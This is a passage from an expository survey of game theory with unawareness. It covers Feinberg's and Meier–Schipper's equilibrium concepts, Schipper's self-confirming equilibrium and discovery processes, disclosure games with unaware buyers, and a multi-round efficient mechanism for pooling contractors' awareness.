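| Alice–Bob, Bob–Alice–Bob and all longer chains of alternating names | No a3 |

Four conditions connect the tables:

- A chain can continue with a player's name exactly when that player appears in the game assigned to the chain so far.
- If Alice thinks that Bob is considering some player or action, she is considering it too.
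- Repeating a name changes nothing, because Alice's view of Bob's view is also her view of how he sees his own view.
- If a view leaves out a player, its payoffs must agree with those of the fuller game for some choice of action by the missing player.

Halpern and Rêgo criticized a similar assumption about missing players in Feinberg's earlier work. They saw no reason why two people who are unaware of the same player should assume the same action for him.

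The conditions imply that what each player sees is also a game with unawareness satisfying the same four conditions. Feinberg values this because the players then describe the situation in the same way as the modeller.

He calls a collection of strategies *extended rationalizable* if, at every chain, the player replies optimally to what she thinks the others do in the games she thinks they see. The collection is an *extended Nash equilibrium* if, in addition, any two chains that lead to the same view of the game, including all further views within it, have the same strategies. This requirement excludes the missed meeting in the two-concert game, because all the chains there share one view.

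In the example with a3, Alice's misjudgment leads to payoffs of 0 and 1 if she expects Bob to play b2. But a2 with b1 is also a Nash equilibrium of the smaller table. If Alice instead expects b1, she replies with a2, Bob replies with b1, and both get 2, so her misjudgment does no harm.

False beliefs about awareness can even help players. Feinberg describes a prisoner's dilemma that Alice and Bob play ten times. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3. Each player is aware of defection but thinks that the other is not, and expects any defection to reveal the option and end cooperation for good. Each therefore plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 2 × 9 + 3 = 21. Defecting in round nine would give only 2 × 8 + 3 = 19, and defecting earlier would give even less. Both follow this plan, are surprised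 in round ten, and end up with 18. If they had known the truth about each other from the start, they would have defected in every round, by the usual equilibrium argument, and got 0.

### Unawareness translated into incomplete information

A game of incomplete information, or Bayesian game, is the standard model for players who are uncertain about one another's payoffs or knowledge. Each player has several possible *types*, each with its own beliefs about the state of the world and the other players' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type plays a best response given its beliefs.

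Feinberg converts any normal-form game with unawareness into such a game. Every chain becomes a state, and every chain that ends in a player's name also becomes one of that player's types. The type "Alice" is certain that she faces the type "Alice–Bob", which is certain that it faces "Alice–Bob–Alice", and so on. An action missing from a view remains formally available there, but its payoff is so low that nobody would choose it.

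As Feinberg shows, the Bayesian Nash equilibria of the converted game coincide with the extended rationalizable strategies of the original, and extended Nash equilibrium is more restrictive. In the example with a3, the type "Alice" may expect b1 and choose a2, while the type "Bob–Alice", the Alice whom Bob has in mind, expects b2 and chooses a3. Bob then replies with b3, and the actual payoffs are 2 and 1. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium because the two Alices are different types, but it is not an extended Nash equilibrium, which requires them to act alike because they have the same view of the game.

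Feinberg concludes that his solution corresponds to no known concept for games of incomplete information. But this result depends on his choice of translation. If we merge all the types that share a view, Alice and Bob have only two types each in this example, and the extra equilibrium disappears. Feinberg allows for this, but argues that deciding which types to merge requires comparing entire hierarchies of views, which amounts to rebuilding the game with unawareness.

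### Bayesian games with unawareness

In 2014, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper instead built unawareness directly into a Bayesian game. They start from a family of state spaces, some more expressive than others. At each state, a player's type is a probability distribution on one of these spaces, and that space represents what she is aware of. A strategy assigns each type an action, possibly chosen at random, from those that type is aware of.

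An equilibrium in this setting is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each type of each player counts as a separate player. If there are finitely many players, states and actions, Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists.

Less aware types cannot conceive of more aware types, so their payoffs do not depend on what the more aware types do. We can therefore find an equilibrium of the whole game by starting with any equilibrium among the less aware types, holding their strategies fixed and solving for those of the more aware types. In the simultaneous concert game, we first choose one of the three equilibria that Colin sees, and then find Rowena's reply. Conversely, every equilibrium of the whole game contains an equilibrium among the less aware types.

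Awareness can make a player worse off. Meier and Schipper give the example of two firms that choose their output at the same time. One firm is unaware of its competitor, and the competitor knows this. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. The unaware firm produces 1/2, as a monopolist would, and the other firm's best reply is 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so the unaware firm earns 1/8. If both firms were aware of each other, each would produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. The unaware firm earns as much as it would if it could commit to its output first.

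### Unawareness perfection

Meier and Schipper also use these games to test whether an equilibrium of an ordinary game survives if the players have slight doubts about what the others are aware of.

The construction starts with an ordinary simultaneous-move game and adds a default action for each player, worse than any other, so that even a player who is unaware of all the real actions can do something. Each player is almost certain that the others are aware of everything, but assigns small probabilities to their being aware of less. These doubts must be broad enough that every combination of the others' actions has positive probability. A Nash equilibrium is *unawareness perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the doubts shrink to zero.

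Pearce's small game illustrates unawareness perfect equilibrium. Both players get 5 unless they choose b and d, in which case both get 0. The pairs (a, c), (b, c) and (a, d) are all Nash equilibria. But suppose player 1 gives probability ε to player 2 being aware only of d and the default action, in which case player 2 would choose d because he knows of nothing better. Then b is worth 5 − 5ε to player 1 and a is worth 5, so player 1 chooses a. Likewise, player 2 chooses c if he suspects that player 1 may be aware only of b. The only unawareness perfect equilibrium is therefore (a, c).

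A Nash equilibrium is unawareness perfect exactly when no player's strategy in it is weakly dominated, and every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. The proof again uses Pearce's Lemma 4, by which an undominated strategy is a best reply to some cautious belief. Meier and Schipper reproduce this belief with opponents who are each aware of a single action besides the default. They give each such opponent the probability the belief requires, then scale all these probabilities down by the same factor. The strategy is a best reply both to the opponents' equilibrium strategies and to this belief, so it is also a best reply to any mixture of the two.

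Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, tests strategies against opponents who make every possible move by mistake with some small probability. Here, opponents always choose the best action they know of, and the uncertainty is about how many actions they know.

### Other ways to define equilibrium

Jing Li represented dynamic games with unawareness in much the same way as Halpern and Rêgo did in 2006, but imposed more consistency. According to Halpern and Rêgo, Li requires a player to act the same way at the same point of two games if she is aware of the same moves of her own there. They do not require this, because a player who discovers that her opponent has another available move may have good reason to change her own behaviour.

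Also in 2006, Tomasz Sadzik added probability to a logic of awareness and knowledge based on Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's, and derived a Bayesian equilibrium from it.

Jernej Čopič and Andrea Galeotti made awareness part of the equilibrium instead of fixing it in the description of the game. They also modelled incomplete information, and *Games with Unawareness* compares their approach to its own. The difference is that Čopič and Galeotti's players all know the actions and participants but may be unaware of one another's types.

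Simon Grant and John Quiggin asked in 2013 how someone could come to suspect her own unawareness. In their model, she cannot deduce that there are propositions she is unaware of, but she can support the idea by induction from her own past discoveries and from seeing that other people overlook things.

### What each framework can express, and what a translation loses

Halpern and Rêgo allow the widest range of beliefs. By dropping some of their conditions, they can represent players who are wrong about the payoffs, about who moves, or about the whole game, and players who suspect that a move is missing and represent it with a placeholder. Their equilibrium still exists in all these cases. But the modeller must list every game that anybody might believe in, and the predictions can depend on how many copies of the same game are on the list, as the missed meeting shows.

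Feinberg's chains leave no such choice, because identical views must lead to identical behaviour. They also cover players who are unaware of other players. But there are infinitely many chains, and they can produce infinitely many views even with three players, two of whom have only one action each. Meier and Schipper's types are more compact and suit situations in which players assign probabilities to one another's awareness. Players in their games move only once, so nobody discovers anything during play.

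Meier and Schipper also translate their games into ordinary Bayesian games. They merge all the state spaces into one and have each type assign probability zero to every state outside the space it was aware of. This flattening leaves the strategies and payoffs unchanged, so both games have the same equilibria. Their translation is closer to the original game than Feinberg's because it keeps the original types, whereas his creates a new type for every chain.

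Even so, the flattened game no longer describes unawareness. Suppose somebody is buying a firm and has never thought of a possible lawsuit. He compares a standard contract with one that is worse for him if there is a lawsuit and another that is worse if there isn't. Neither extra clause means anything to him, so he may be indifferent among all three. In the flattened game he gives the lawsuit probability zero, so he is certain there will be none and must prefer the standard contract to the last one.

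Flattening also causes a problem with actions. Suppose a player can choose a or b but is unaware of b. After flattening, he knows what b is and is certain that he cannot choose it. He could test this by trying b, but the flattened game does not specify what would happen at states where b is unavailable. A reviewer objected that a player who is certain of his options has no reason to test them. Meier and Schipper reply that the rules of a game should cover whatever players might do, rational or not, especially since many solution concepts rely on small departures from rationality.

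## Equilibrium as a resting point: discovery and self-confirming play

Game theorists usually interpret Nash equilibrium either as the result of learning, where players have faced the same situation so often that each has learned what the others do, or as an agreement or convention that nobody gains by breaking. In 2009 Heifetz and colleagues decided against using equilibrium for games with unawareness because they found both interpretations difficult to apply. An increase in awareness is "by definition a shock or a surprise". Afterwards the player faces a game she has never played, so she has had no chance to learn how the others play it or to agree with them on how to continue. Schipper repeated this objection in April 2026, though he had shown in 2021 what kind of equilibrium remains possible once players make no further discoveries.

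### Equilibrium as a description of a single play

A defender of generalized Nash equilibrium can answer that it is meant to describe a single play of the game, not the end of a process. In that play, each player replies optimally given her beliefs about the game and the other players. A discovery during play is then no objection, because the definition already gives the player a separate local strategy for the game she discovers. Rêgo and Halpern proved a link between their equilibrium and rationalizability, which gives this reading some support because rationalizability also requires no history of play.

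The single-play reading keeps the definition of equilibrium but loses the coordination that made equilibrium attractive. In the plain two-concert game, equilibrium rules out a missed meeting only because it requires Colin to be right about where Rowena is going. Experience or an agreement could make him right. Without them, he can only reason about what a rational Rowena might do, and that reasoning allows him to go to S while she goes to B.

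The two readings also differ in whether they predict later play. A single-play equilibrium predicts only the play it describes, while a resting point should persist when the players meet again. Schipper points out that applied work on unawareness uses both equilibrium and rationalizability, and that the time horizon of its predictions depends on how one interprets the solution concept.

The objection applies to games with unawareness when play itself changes a player's view of the game. It does not apply if, for example, Rowena and Colin have met at the Bach concert every week for years and she has never mentioned Mozart. They then have a convention, and his experience confirms it.

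### A game that rational players cannot repeat

Schipper illustrates the difficulty with a principal who can do a task herself or delegate it to an agent. If she delegates, the agent chooses ℓ, m or r, but she has never thought of m. These are the payoffs, as Schipper printed them in a 2018 version of the paper:

| What happens | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal does the work herself | 1 | 7 |
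| She delegates and the agent chooses ℓ | 10 | 5 |
| She delegates and the agent chooses m | 0 | 10 |
| She delegates and the agent chooses r | 5 | 6 |

In the smaller tree, which is all the principal can see, delegating gives her 10 or 5 and doing the work gives her 1. She therefore delegates, whatever she expects the agent to do. The agent then chooses m, which gives him his highest payoff, 10, and gives her 0. Schipper kept the game this simple so that every solution concept proposed for games with unawareness would give the same answer.

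This outcome cannot recur among rational players. The principal now knows about m and expects 0 from delegating, so next time she does the work herself and gets 1. The agent gets 7 instead of 10. *Self-confirming Games* uses the term "self-destroying" for games like this, in which rational play overturns some player's view of the game.

### Three conditions for a resting point

To define an equilibrium that can last, Schipper has to represent what players think once the game is over. He therefore adds information sets at the endings, with a further condition, I7. At an ending, a player knows that the game is over, and all the endings in her information set give her the payoff she has received. She need not know the others' payoffs or exactly which ending has occurred.

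Because of I7, the principal cannot overlook m. By perfect recall she remembers delegating, and in the smaller tree delegating gives her 10 or 5. She has received 0, so her information set at this ending must lie in the larger tree.

A profile of pure strategies is a *self-confirming equilibrium* if it meets the following conditions for every player:

- (0) Awareness is constant: a single tree contains all of her information sets that occur in play.
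- (i) She is rational: for some belief system, her strategy is rational at each of these information sets where she moves.
- (ii) Play confirms her beliefs: with the same belief system, she is certain at the end that the others used strategies leading to what she has observed, and she already held this belief at each of her earlier information sets.

Condition (0) allows different players to see different trees, as long as each player's own tree stays the same during play. Under condition (ii), a player learns nothing during play, because she expected everything she observes. None of the conditions restricts her beliefs about moves that do not occur.

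Even ordinary games may have no self-confirming equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would have done better by showing the other side, and would have known that if her beliefs had been correct. Schipper therefore also defines self-confirming equilibrium in behaviour strategies. At the end of play, a player must be certain that the others randomize as they actually do at every information set that occurs in play, as far as she can conceive of it.

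Under this definition, every ordinary finite game with perfect recall has a self-confirming equilibrium. Condition (0) holds because there is only one tree. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, Kuhn's theorem lets us convert it into behaviour strategies, and players who expect exactly this behaviour satisfy conditions (i) and (ii).

The converse does not hold, because a self-confirming equilibrium may rest on a mistake that no player discovers. In Halpern and Rêgo's game between A and B, A does better by continuing than by stopping only if B would then choose x. Suppose both players are fully aware and B would choose x, but A believes he would choose y. She stops, so she never finds out that she is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since A would gain by continuing.

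In the delegation game, by contrast, condition (i) requires the principal to delegate and the agent to choose m. The principal's information set is then in the smaller tree at the start and in the larger one at the end, which violates condition (0). Randomizing does not help because each player has only one rational action, so the game has no self-confirming equilibrium.

Schipper identifies a class of games in which the problem cannot arise. A game has *common constant awareness* if a single tree contains every player's information set at every node of the most expressive tree. Every finite game of this kind has a self-confirming equilibrium, because the players are in effect playing an ordinary game on that tree, though they may all be unaware of the same moves. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as a richer version of the delegation game will show.

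The concert game shows a gap in condition (0). Suppose Rowena tells Colin about M because she expects him to go to S otherwise, and they meet at M. Colin's first information set comes after she has told him, so all his information sets during play lie in T. The three conditions hold, although he has just discovered M. The modeller can close the gap by also giving Colin an information set at the start of the evening, for example by adding a move with only one action.

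### What changes after a discovery

Schipper uses the term *discovered version* for the game that the players face next time. It has the same players, trees and payoffs as the original, but different information sets. For each player i, let Kᵢ be the smallest tree that contains everything she was aware of at any point in play. Awareness only grows, so if play follows a single path, Kᵢ is the tree she sees at the end.

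Now take a node n in the most expressive tree. If her old information set hᵢ(n) lay in Kᵢ or a less expressive tree, her new one is

hᵢ*(n) = {k ∈ Kᵢ : hᵢ(k) = hᵢ(n)}.

The new information set consists of all the nodes of Kᵢ at which the player had the same old information set. In the delegation game, let n be the principal's first node in the larger tree and n' its copy in the smaller one. Her old information set at n was {n'}. She had this information set at no other node of the larger tree, so her new one is {n}, and she knows about m from the start.

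Lifting an information set in this way gives a player awareness but no information about earlier moves. Suppose Colin chooses a concert without having seen whether Rowena went to B or S, and he learns only on the way home that he could have gone to M. In the discovered version, his information set lies in a tree that includes M, but it still contains a node where Rowena went to B and one where she went to S, so he still doesn't know which she chose.

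The definition also covers trees less expressive than Kᵢ, which matter because a less aware opponent may have such a tree in mind when he thinks about player i. In such a tree, her new information set consists of nodes of that same tree, so she appears to be aware of everything in it. If her old information set lay in a tree that Kᵢ does not contain, it stays unchanged.

Schipper proves that the discovered version is unique and satisfies all the conditions for a game with unawareness. No player is less aware in it than before, and nodes that a player could not tell apart remain indistinguishable to her. The discovered version depends only on the path of play, so what Rowena would have done at a node she did not reach makes no difference to what Colin discovers.

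Because the physical tree stays the same, it must include from the start everything players could do after a discovery. The concert game's tree is missing a branch for Colin to go to M after Rowena's silence. This omission was harmless as long as he had never heard of M. But once she has told him, the discovered version is in effect the game with the car, where Colin knows about M but cannot go there unless she tells him again. Representing the story properly requires adding the missing branch, which condition I4 allows. With that branch, Colin goes to M the next time whether or not Rowena speaks, she goes there too, and they get 6 and 2.

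### How discoveries come to an end

A discovered version may lead to further discoveries. To follow the sequence, Schipper uses a stochastic game, a model in which the players' behaviour determines which of several games they play next. The states are all the games with unawareness that one can build on the same physical tree. If the players use the strategy profile s in game Γ, the probability of moving to Γ' is

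τ(Γ' | Γ, s) = 1 if Γ' is the discovered version of Γ given s, and 0 otherwise.

A *discovery process* adds a rule for each player that specifies which strategy, or which probabilities over strategies, she uses in each game. The rule is the modeller's description of her play. She could not choose it herself, because she would need to be aware of every game in advance and would have nothing left to discover. A game is *self-confirming* in a given process if it is absorbing, meaning that the players keep playing it once they reach it.

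Every discovery process reaches a self-confirming game. Each change of game makes at least one player more aware and nobody less aware, so the process can never return to a game it has left. Because only finitely many games have the same finite physical tree, the changes must eventually stop.

Which game they end up in depends on how they play. In the concert game with the added branch, if Rowena always stays silent and both go to B, Colin never hears about M and the original game is self-confirming. If she tells him even once, the process moves to the game in which both know about M. Rowena gets 3 and Colin gets 1 each time in the first case, compared with 2 and 6 in the second.

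Schipper considers only *rationalizable* discovery processes, in which the players use only strongly rationalizable strategies in each game. Such a strategy always exists, so such a process does too. He argues that players who reason this way throughout the process would not stop once they settle into a convention, so he places the same requirement on the equilibrium. In the game between A and B, this excludes the equilibrium in which A stops, because she can no longer believe that B would choose y.

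His main theorem guarantees a resting point for every finite game with unawareness. At least one rationalizable discovery process that starts from the game ends in a self-confirming one, where the players have a self-confirming equilibrium in strongly rationalizable strategies. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a process that gives every strongly rationalizable strategy positive probability in every game. It must eventually reach a self-confirming game, Γ*.
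2. In Γ*, no combination of these strategies can lead to a discovery, since otherwise the players would leave Γ* with positive probability. Each player's awareness is therefore constant along every path that such strategies can produce.
3. Restrict the players to these strategies. By Nash's theorem, the restricted game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. It is also an equilibrium without the restriction, because a player who believes that the others use strongly rationalizable strategies always has a best reply that is strongly rationalizable too.
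4. Convert this equilibrium into behaviour strategies. Players who expect this behaviour satisfy all three conditions.

The fourth step uses Kuhn's theorem for games with unawareness, so it needs the stronger condition of nondelusion that Foo and Schipper later added.

The third step also needs a correction. The printed proof wrongly assumes that if nobody discovers anything, a player's payoff in the tree she sees equals her actual payoff. For a counterexample, take the concert game without Rowena's opening choice, so that she can go to M but cannot tell Colin about it. She would get 0 there, so she has no reason to go. Suppose Rowena actually goes to B, while Colin goes to S and the Rowena he imagines also goes to S. Colin gets 3 in his tree but actually gets 0, even though he discovers nothing. The equilibrium therefore has to be based on what the players really do. In this example, Rowena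 and Colin can both go to B, with Colin expecting her there.

### Differences in awareness that never disappear

The principal and the agent end up with the same view of their game, but this does not always happen. In the four-tree version of the example, Schipper also gives the principal an action, z, that the agent has never thought of. She can take it after he chooses ℓ. Both get their highest payoffs when she delegates, he chooses ℓ, and she then takes z.

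The agent has no reason to choose ℓ, however, because m looks better to him. When the principal delegates, he chooses m, and she discovers m. She is then aware of everything and knows that he is unaware of z. She expects him to choose m again, so she does the work herself. As a result, the agent never gets to choose again and she never gets to use z. Rational play leads to no further discoveries, so the game is self-confirming even though the players' views of it remain different. It also has a self-confirming equilibrium, which shows that such an equilibrium can exist without common constant awareness.

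Both players would gain if the principal could tell the agent about z, but the game gives her no way to. In other games, no player has a reason to tell another about an unknown action. In 2018, Schipper used a different extension, in which the principal has an additional action at the start that gives her −1 and the agent 8. She would never take it, so the agent never discovers it, and the action makes no difference to how they play.

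A mistake can lead to a better result than rational play. Suppose that in the game with z, the agent irrationally chooses ℓ the first time. The principal then takes z, and the agent discovers it. If they play rationally afterwards, the principal always delegates, the agent always chooses ℓ, and the principal always takes z. This time the principal remains unaware of something, because the agent never has a reason to choose m. So if the modeller considers both m and ℓ possible in the first round, a single discovery process can end in either of two self-confirming games.

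Another example from 2018 shows the same effect when the players can talk to each other. They face this table:

| | Column player: L | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: U** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row player: D** | 3, −1 | 4, 4 |

The row player is unaware of his own action D, and the column player is unaware of her own action R. Each knows both of the other's actions and can mention them before they choose. The row player doesn't mention R because he fears she would play it, leaving him with −1 instead of 2. She doesn't mention D because he would play it, leaving her with −1 instead of 0. They therefore stay at U and L, with payoffs of 2 for him and 0 for her.

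If one player reveals the secret, the other has a reason to speak too. Once the column player knows about R, she wants the row player to know about D, because they can then choose D and R and get 4 each. They never reach this outcome because both rationally stay silent.

### Players who look only at the current game

Schipper assumes that the same players meet every time. If opponents changed within a large population, each player would also have to track how many others are aware of what, as far as she can conceive of it. He also assumes that players are impatient, so each maximizes her payoff in the current game without considering what her opponent may discover before the next one. This keeps players from strategically teaching each other, and it is a common assumption in research on how players learn the equilibrium of a single game.

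Whether impatience matters depends on the game. In the original delegation game, even a patient agent has no reason to conceal m. He gets 10 once and then 7 each time if he reveals it, but only 6 each time if he conceals it by always choosing r.

In the hiding game, Rowena can get more over two evenings by waiting to go to M. If she keeps silent and goes to M on the first evening, she gets 4, while Colin goes to B and gets 0. In his tree he always gets 1 at B, so by I7 he must discover M. On the second evening, if the tree has a branch for him to go there, they meet at M and she gets only 2, for a total of 6. If she instead goes to B with him on the first evening, he gets the 1 he expects and she gets 3. She can then go to M on the second evening and get 4, for a total of 7. Schipper's discovery process excludes this plan because going to B is not rational if she considers only the first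 evening.

A modeller who wants players to look ahead over a fixed number of rounds can treat all the rounds as one large game. Schipper does this with the battle of the sexes played twice. In each round, player 1 can take an outside option worth 2 to her instead of playing, but player 2 is initially unaware of it. If she plays in the first round, he cannot infer anything from her decision. She can instead take the option in the first round, which makes him aware of it, and turn it down in the second. He then infers that she is going to B and joins her. With the payoffs used for Rowena and Colin, she gets a total of 2 + 3 = 5.

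When the players play the two rounds again, player 2 knows about the option from the start. Player 1 now turns it down and they meet at B in both rounds. This is the only self-confirming equilibrium in strongly rationalizable strategies. The method does not extend to games with infinitely many rounds, because the model requires a finite tree.

### Other assumptions behind the resting point

The theorem describes how discoveries end but does not model how players then learn to predict one another. For the learning step, Schipper relies on earlier research on ordinary games, including Battigalli and Bordoli's learning model for self-confirming equilibrium in strongly rationalizable strategies.

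I7 is a strong assumption in some settings. Schipper mentions Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without immediately realizing that the radiation was harmful. In the model, a player who makes a discovery must know by the end of the game about any harm it has done her. Schipper defends the assumption by arguing that if important consequences come later, the game leaves out part of the relevant situation.

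One can also assume only that each player is rational, without requiring her to think about whether the others are, which may be more realistic in an experiment. This weaker assumption would generally allow more discoveries and therefore more self-confirming games, but it would still rule out some of them. In the game with z, for example, the agent would still choose m in the first round.

The equilibrium may demand too little in other respects. Schipper describes a game in which both players' awareness is constant, but player 1 believes that player 2 will discover something when the game ends. A natural further requirement would be that each player also believes the others' awareness is constant. But to guarantee that an equilibrium meeting this requirement exists, the family of trees would have to include a tree that represents what all the players' trees have in common.

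In Schipper's extension to players who suspect that they are missing something, players can still have that suspicion at a resting point only if they decide not to investigate it further.

Mamoru Kaneko and Jeffrey Kline take a different approach, inductive game theory, in which players build their view of a game from experience. According to Schipper, they assume that players occasionally try other actions for reasons outside the model and may forget features of the game they rarely encounter. Forgetting would undermine Schipper's convergence argument, since players could then return to a game they had left.

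Tada has developed the approach for games in which all players move once, at the same time, using sets of strategies that are *closed under rational behaviour*. Such a set contains every best reply to any belief that the other players will stay within it. Play can therefore settle into such a set, which rational players have no reason to leave, even if it does not settle on a single equilibrium.

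## Disclosure, screening and mechanisms with unaware participants

At a resting point, players have stopped making discoveries. Many applications concern an earlier moment, when a seller, contractor or adviser decides whether to mention a possibility that someone else has never thought of. The listener may then wonder why the speaker mentioned it. Economists can use rationalizability and conditional dominance to model the listener's reasoning without assuming that the players have any experience of each other.

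### The announcer game

Heifetz and colleagues adapted an example from Ozbay's *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (2007). One of three states will occur. An announcer knows how likely each one is: either a particular state is certain, or all three are equally likely. A decision-maker then chooses left, middle or right, and both players receive the same payoff:

| What the announcer knows | Left | Middle | Right |
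|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 is certain** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2 is certain** | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **State 3 is certain** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All three are equally likely** | 5/3 | 5/3 | 2 |

The decision-maker has only ever thought of state 1. Before she chooses, the announcer can make her aware of state 2, state 3, both or neither, but he cannot tell her which row of the table is true.

The model has four trees, one for each set of states she may be aware of when she chooses. If she hears only about state 2, she is certain of state 1, is certain of state 2, or thinks the two are equally likely. In the last case, left is worth 1.5, middle 2.5 and right 2. If she hears only about state 3 and thinks states 1 and 3 are equally likely, left is worth 2.5, middle 0 and right 2.

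### Five rounds of cautious reasoning

Prudent rationalizability leaves the decision-maker with a single strategy: left after silence, middle after news of state 2, left after news of state 3, and right after news of both. The elimination takes five rounds:

1. After silence, the decision-maker chooses left, which gives her 3. After news of state 3 alone, left is never worse than right, and it is better unless state 3 is certain. Because she is cautious, she chooses left here too. After news of state 2, alone or with state 3, she can still justify any of the three actions. The announcer may so far expect any reply to any announcement, so all his strategies survive.
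2. The announcer now expects left after silence or news of state 3 alone, and considers all three replies possible if he mentions state 2. If state 1 or state 3 is certain, left gives him the most he can get, so he does not risk mentioning state 2. If state 2 is certain or all three are equally likely, no reply is worse for him than left, and some are better. He therefore mentions state 2, alone or with state 3.
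3. If the decision-maker hears about state 2 alone, she now rules out that state 1 is certain. Middle gives her 5 or 2.5, more than either alternative. If she hears about both states, either state 2 is certain or all three are equally likely. Right is then always better than left, but middle is better still if she thinks the probability that state 2 is certain is above 1/10.
4. If state 2 is certain, the announcer gets 5 by mentioning it alone, whereas mentioning both states might lead her to choose right, for a payoff of 2. If all three are equally likely, mentioning state 2 alone gives him 5/3, and mentioning both gives him 5/3 or 2. So he mentions both only when all three are equally likely.
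5. After news of both states, the decision-maker therefore chooses right.

The players get the highest possible payoff in every row of the table, although the decision-maker may never learn the true situation. For example, if state 3 is certain and the announcer says nothing, she chooses left expecting a payoff of 3 and gets 2.

Heifetz and colleagues' proposition is correct, but their published three-round proof has a gap. They assume that when state 2 is certain, the announcer already has reason in round two not to mention both states. But in that round he may still fear that the listener will choose badly after hearing about state 2 alone.

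### What goes wrong without caution

Strong rationalizability excludes very little in this game. It keeps all of the announcer's strategies and 18 of the decision-maker's 81.

If state 1 is certain, the announcer can secure 3 by saying nothing, but mentioning state 2 is also strongly rationalizable if he is sure that she will choose left anyway. She may infer from the mention that state 2 is certain and choose middle, and then both get 0. If state 2 is certain, he may keep quiet because he is sure she would choose left even after hearing about it, and then both get 0 instead of 5. A cautious announcer avoids both mistakes because he allows for replies other than the one he considers most likely.

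Ozbay used awareness equilibrium as the equilibrium concept for such games and added a condition called the reasoning refinement. Heifetz and colleagues explain that the refinement reflects the same idea as caution does here, that an announcer who wants the decision-maker to choose left should not mention state 2 when silence is enough. The decision-maker's prudent strategy is her only strategy that is part of an awareness equilibrium satisfying the refinement.

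The two methods therefore give the same prediction of what she does, but prudent rationalizability does so without assuming an equilibrium. That assumption is hard to justify when she has only just heard of some of the states.

In the announcer game, both players want the same thing. Filiz-Ozbay studied a related case with conflicting interests, in which an insurer knows of risks that a customer has never thought of. Heifetz and colleagues report that in equilibrium the insurer does not always mention all the relevant risks.

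### Sellers who can prove their quality

Caution also matters when a seller can prove how good her product is. Suppose quality is low, medium or high, and the seller can certify any range that contains the true quality. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more he buys. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that in sequential equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst quality in the certified range, and the seller always certifies a range whose lowest quality is the true one. The buyer therefore learns the quality, which economists call unraveling.

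Heifetz and colleagues obtain the same result from prudent rationalizability. A cautious seller of a high-quality product certifies that its quality is high, because she might sell less with a vaguer certificate. The buyer can infer that a certificate for "medium or high" does not come from a high-quality seller, so he buys the quantity suited to medium quality. A medium-quality seller therefore rules out low quality in her certificate, and the buyer concludes that any certificate allowing for low quality comes from a low-quality seller.

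This chain does not start under strong rationalizability. A high-quality seller may issue a vague certificate because she is sure the buyer will be optimistic, which makes his optimism reasonable.

Unawareness can also prevent unraveling. Suppose a product's quality is either low or high, and the product may also have a property that makes a low-quality product worse and a high-quality product better. The buyer has never thought of this property. A seller whose high-quality product has it will tell him, since he then buys more. A seller whose low-quality product has it will certify only that the quality is low. If the buyer knew that products could have this property, he would take her silence as bad news. But he cannot notice that she has left anything out, so he buys more than he would if he knew the truth.

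Li and Schipper have tested both parts of this theory in the laboratory. In 2020 they used prudent rationalizability to estimate how many steps of reasoning subjects performed in disclosure games, because it makes a prediction for every number of rounds. Subjects' behaviour only partially identifies this number, because a buyer who assumes the worst about a vague certificate may have reasoned through every step or may just be pessimistic, which round one already allows.

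In a separate experiment, first reported in 2018, Li and Schipper studied disclosure under unawareness. Heifetz and colleagues say its results give "some support" to the prediction that unraveling can fail. Such experiments are hard to design because subjects who read about a property in the instructions become aware of it.

### Why an ordinary auction does not pool awareness

So far only one player has had something to reveal, but in a large building project, each contractor may know of problems that the others and the client have never considered. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) ask how to choose the best outcome given everything the participants are collectively aware of.

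Raising awareness is different from giving information. The sentence "We may or may not find an unexploded bomb when we dig near the railway station" is a tautology, so it conveys no information. But it can make a client think of the bomb, and then she can ask every contractor what removing it would cost.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms are the standard way to reach an efficient decision when people have private information. Each participant reports her values, the organizer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

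Pram and Schipper use an example with two bidders to show that this is not enough under unawareness. Bidder 1 is fully aware and values an object at 2. Bidder 2 values it at 1, but only because she is unaware of something that would raise her value to 3. If both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins, pays 1 and gains 1, although the object is worth more to bidder 2. He has no reason to tell her what she is missing, because she could then bid 3 and win, and he would gain nothing.

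Even if everyone wanted to share what they know, one round of reports would not be enough. Bidder 2 cannot report a value of 3 until she learns what makes the object worth that much to her, so she needs a chance to revise her report.

### Reporting, pooling and elaborating

Pram and Schipper's solution is a mechanism with several rounds and a mediator. They illustrate the steps with two contractors who have each overlooked part of a job:

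1. *Report.* Each contractor submits an itemized description of her costs. Contractor 1 lists item a at 23 and item b at 41, for a total of 64. Contractor 2 lists b at 38 and c at 29, for a total of 67.
2. *Pool.* The mediator combines the items and tells both contractors that the job involves a, b and c. Neither contractor had this complete list.
3. *Elaborate.* Each contractor adds what she left out but may not change what she has already reported. Contractor 1 adds 16 for item c, which brings her total to 80.
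4. *Stop.* If the new reports mention further items, the mediator pools them again. Once nobody adds anything, the organizer chooses the efficient outcome and makes the payments. Here, contractor 1 gets the job because her total is still lower.

If everyone reports truthfully, the process takes at most three rounds of reports. The first pools awareness, the second contains the elaborations, and the third confirms that nobody has more to add.

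The organizer may also be unaware of relevant possibilities, so she cannot list every outcome in advance. Instead she commits to choosing whatever is efficient given the final reports. A court could check afterwards whether she did.

### Paying people to reveal what they know

The payment to participant i has three parts:

payment to i = (total value of the outcome to the others) + yᵢ + aᵢ.

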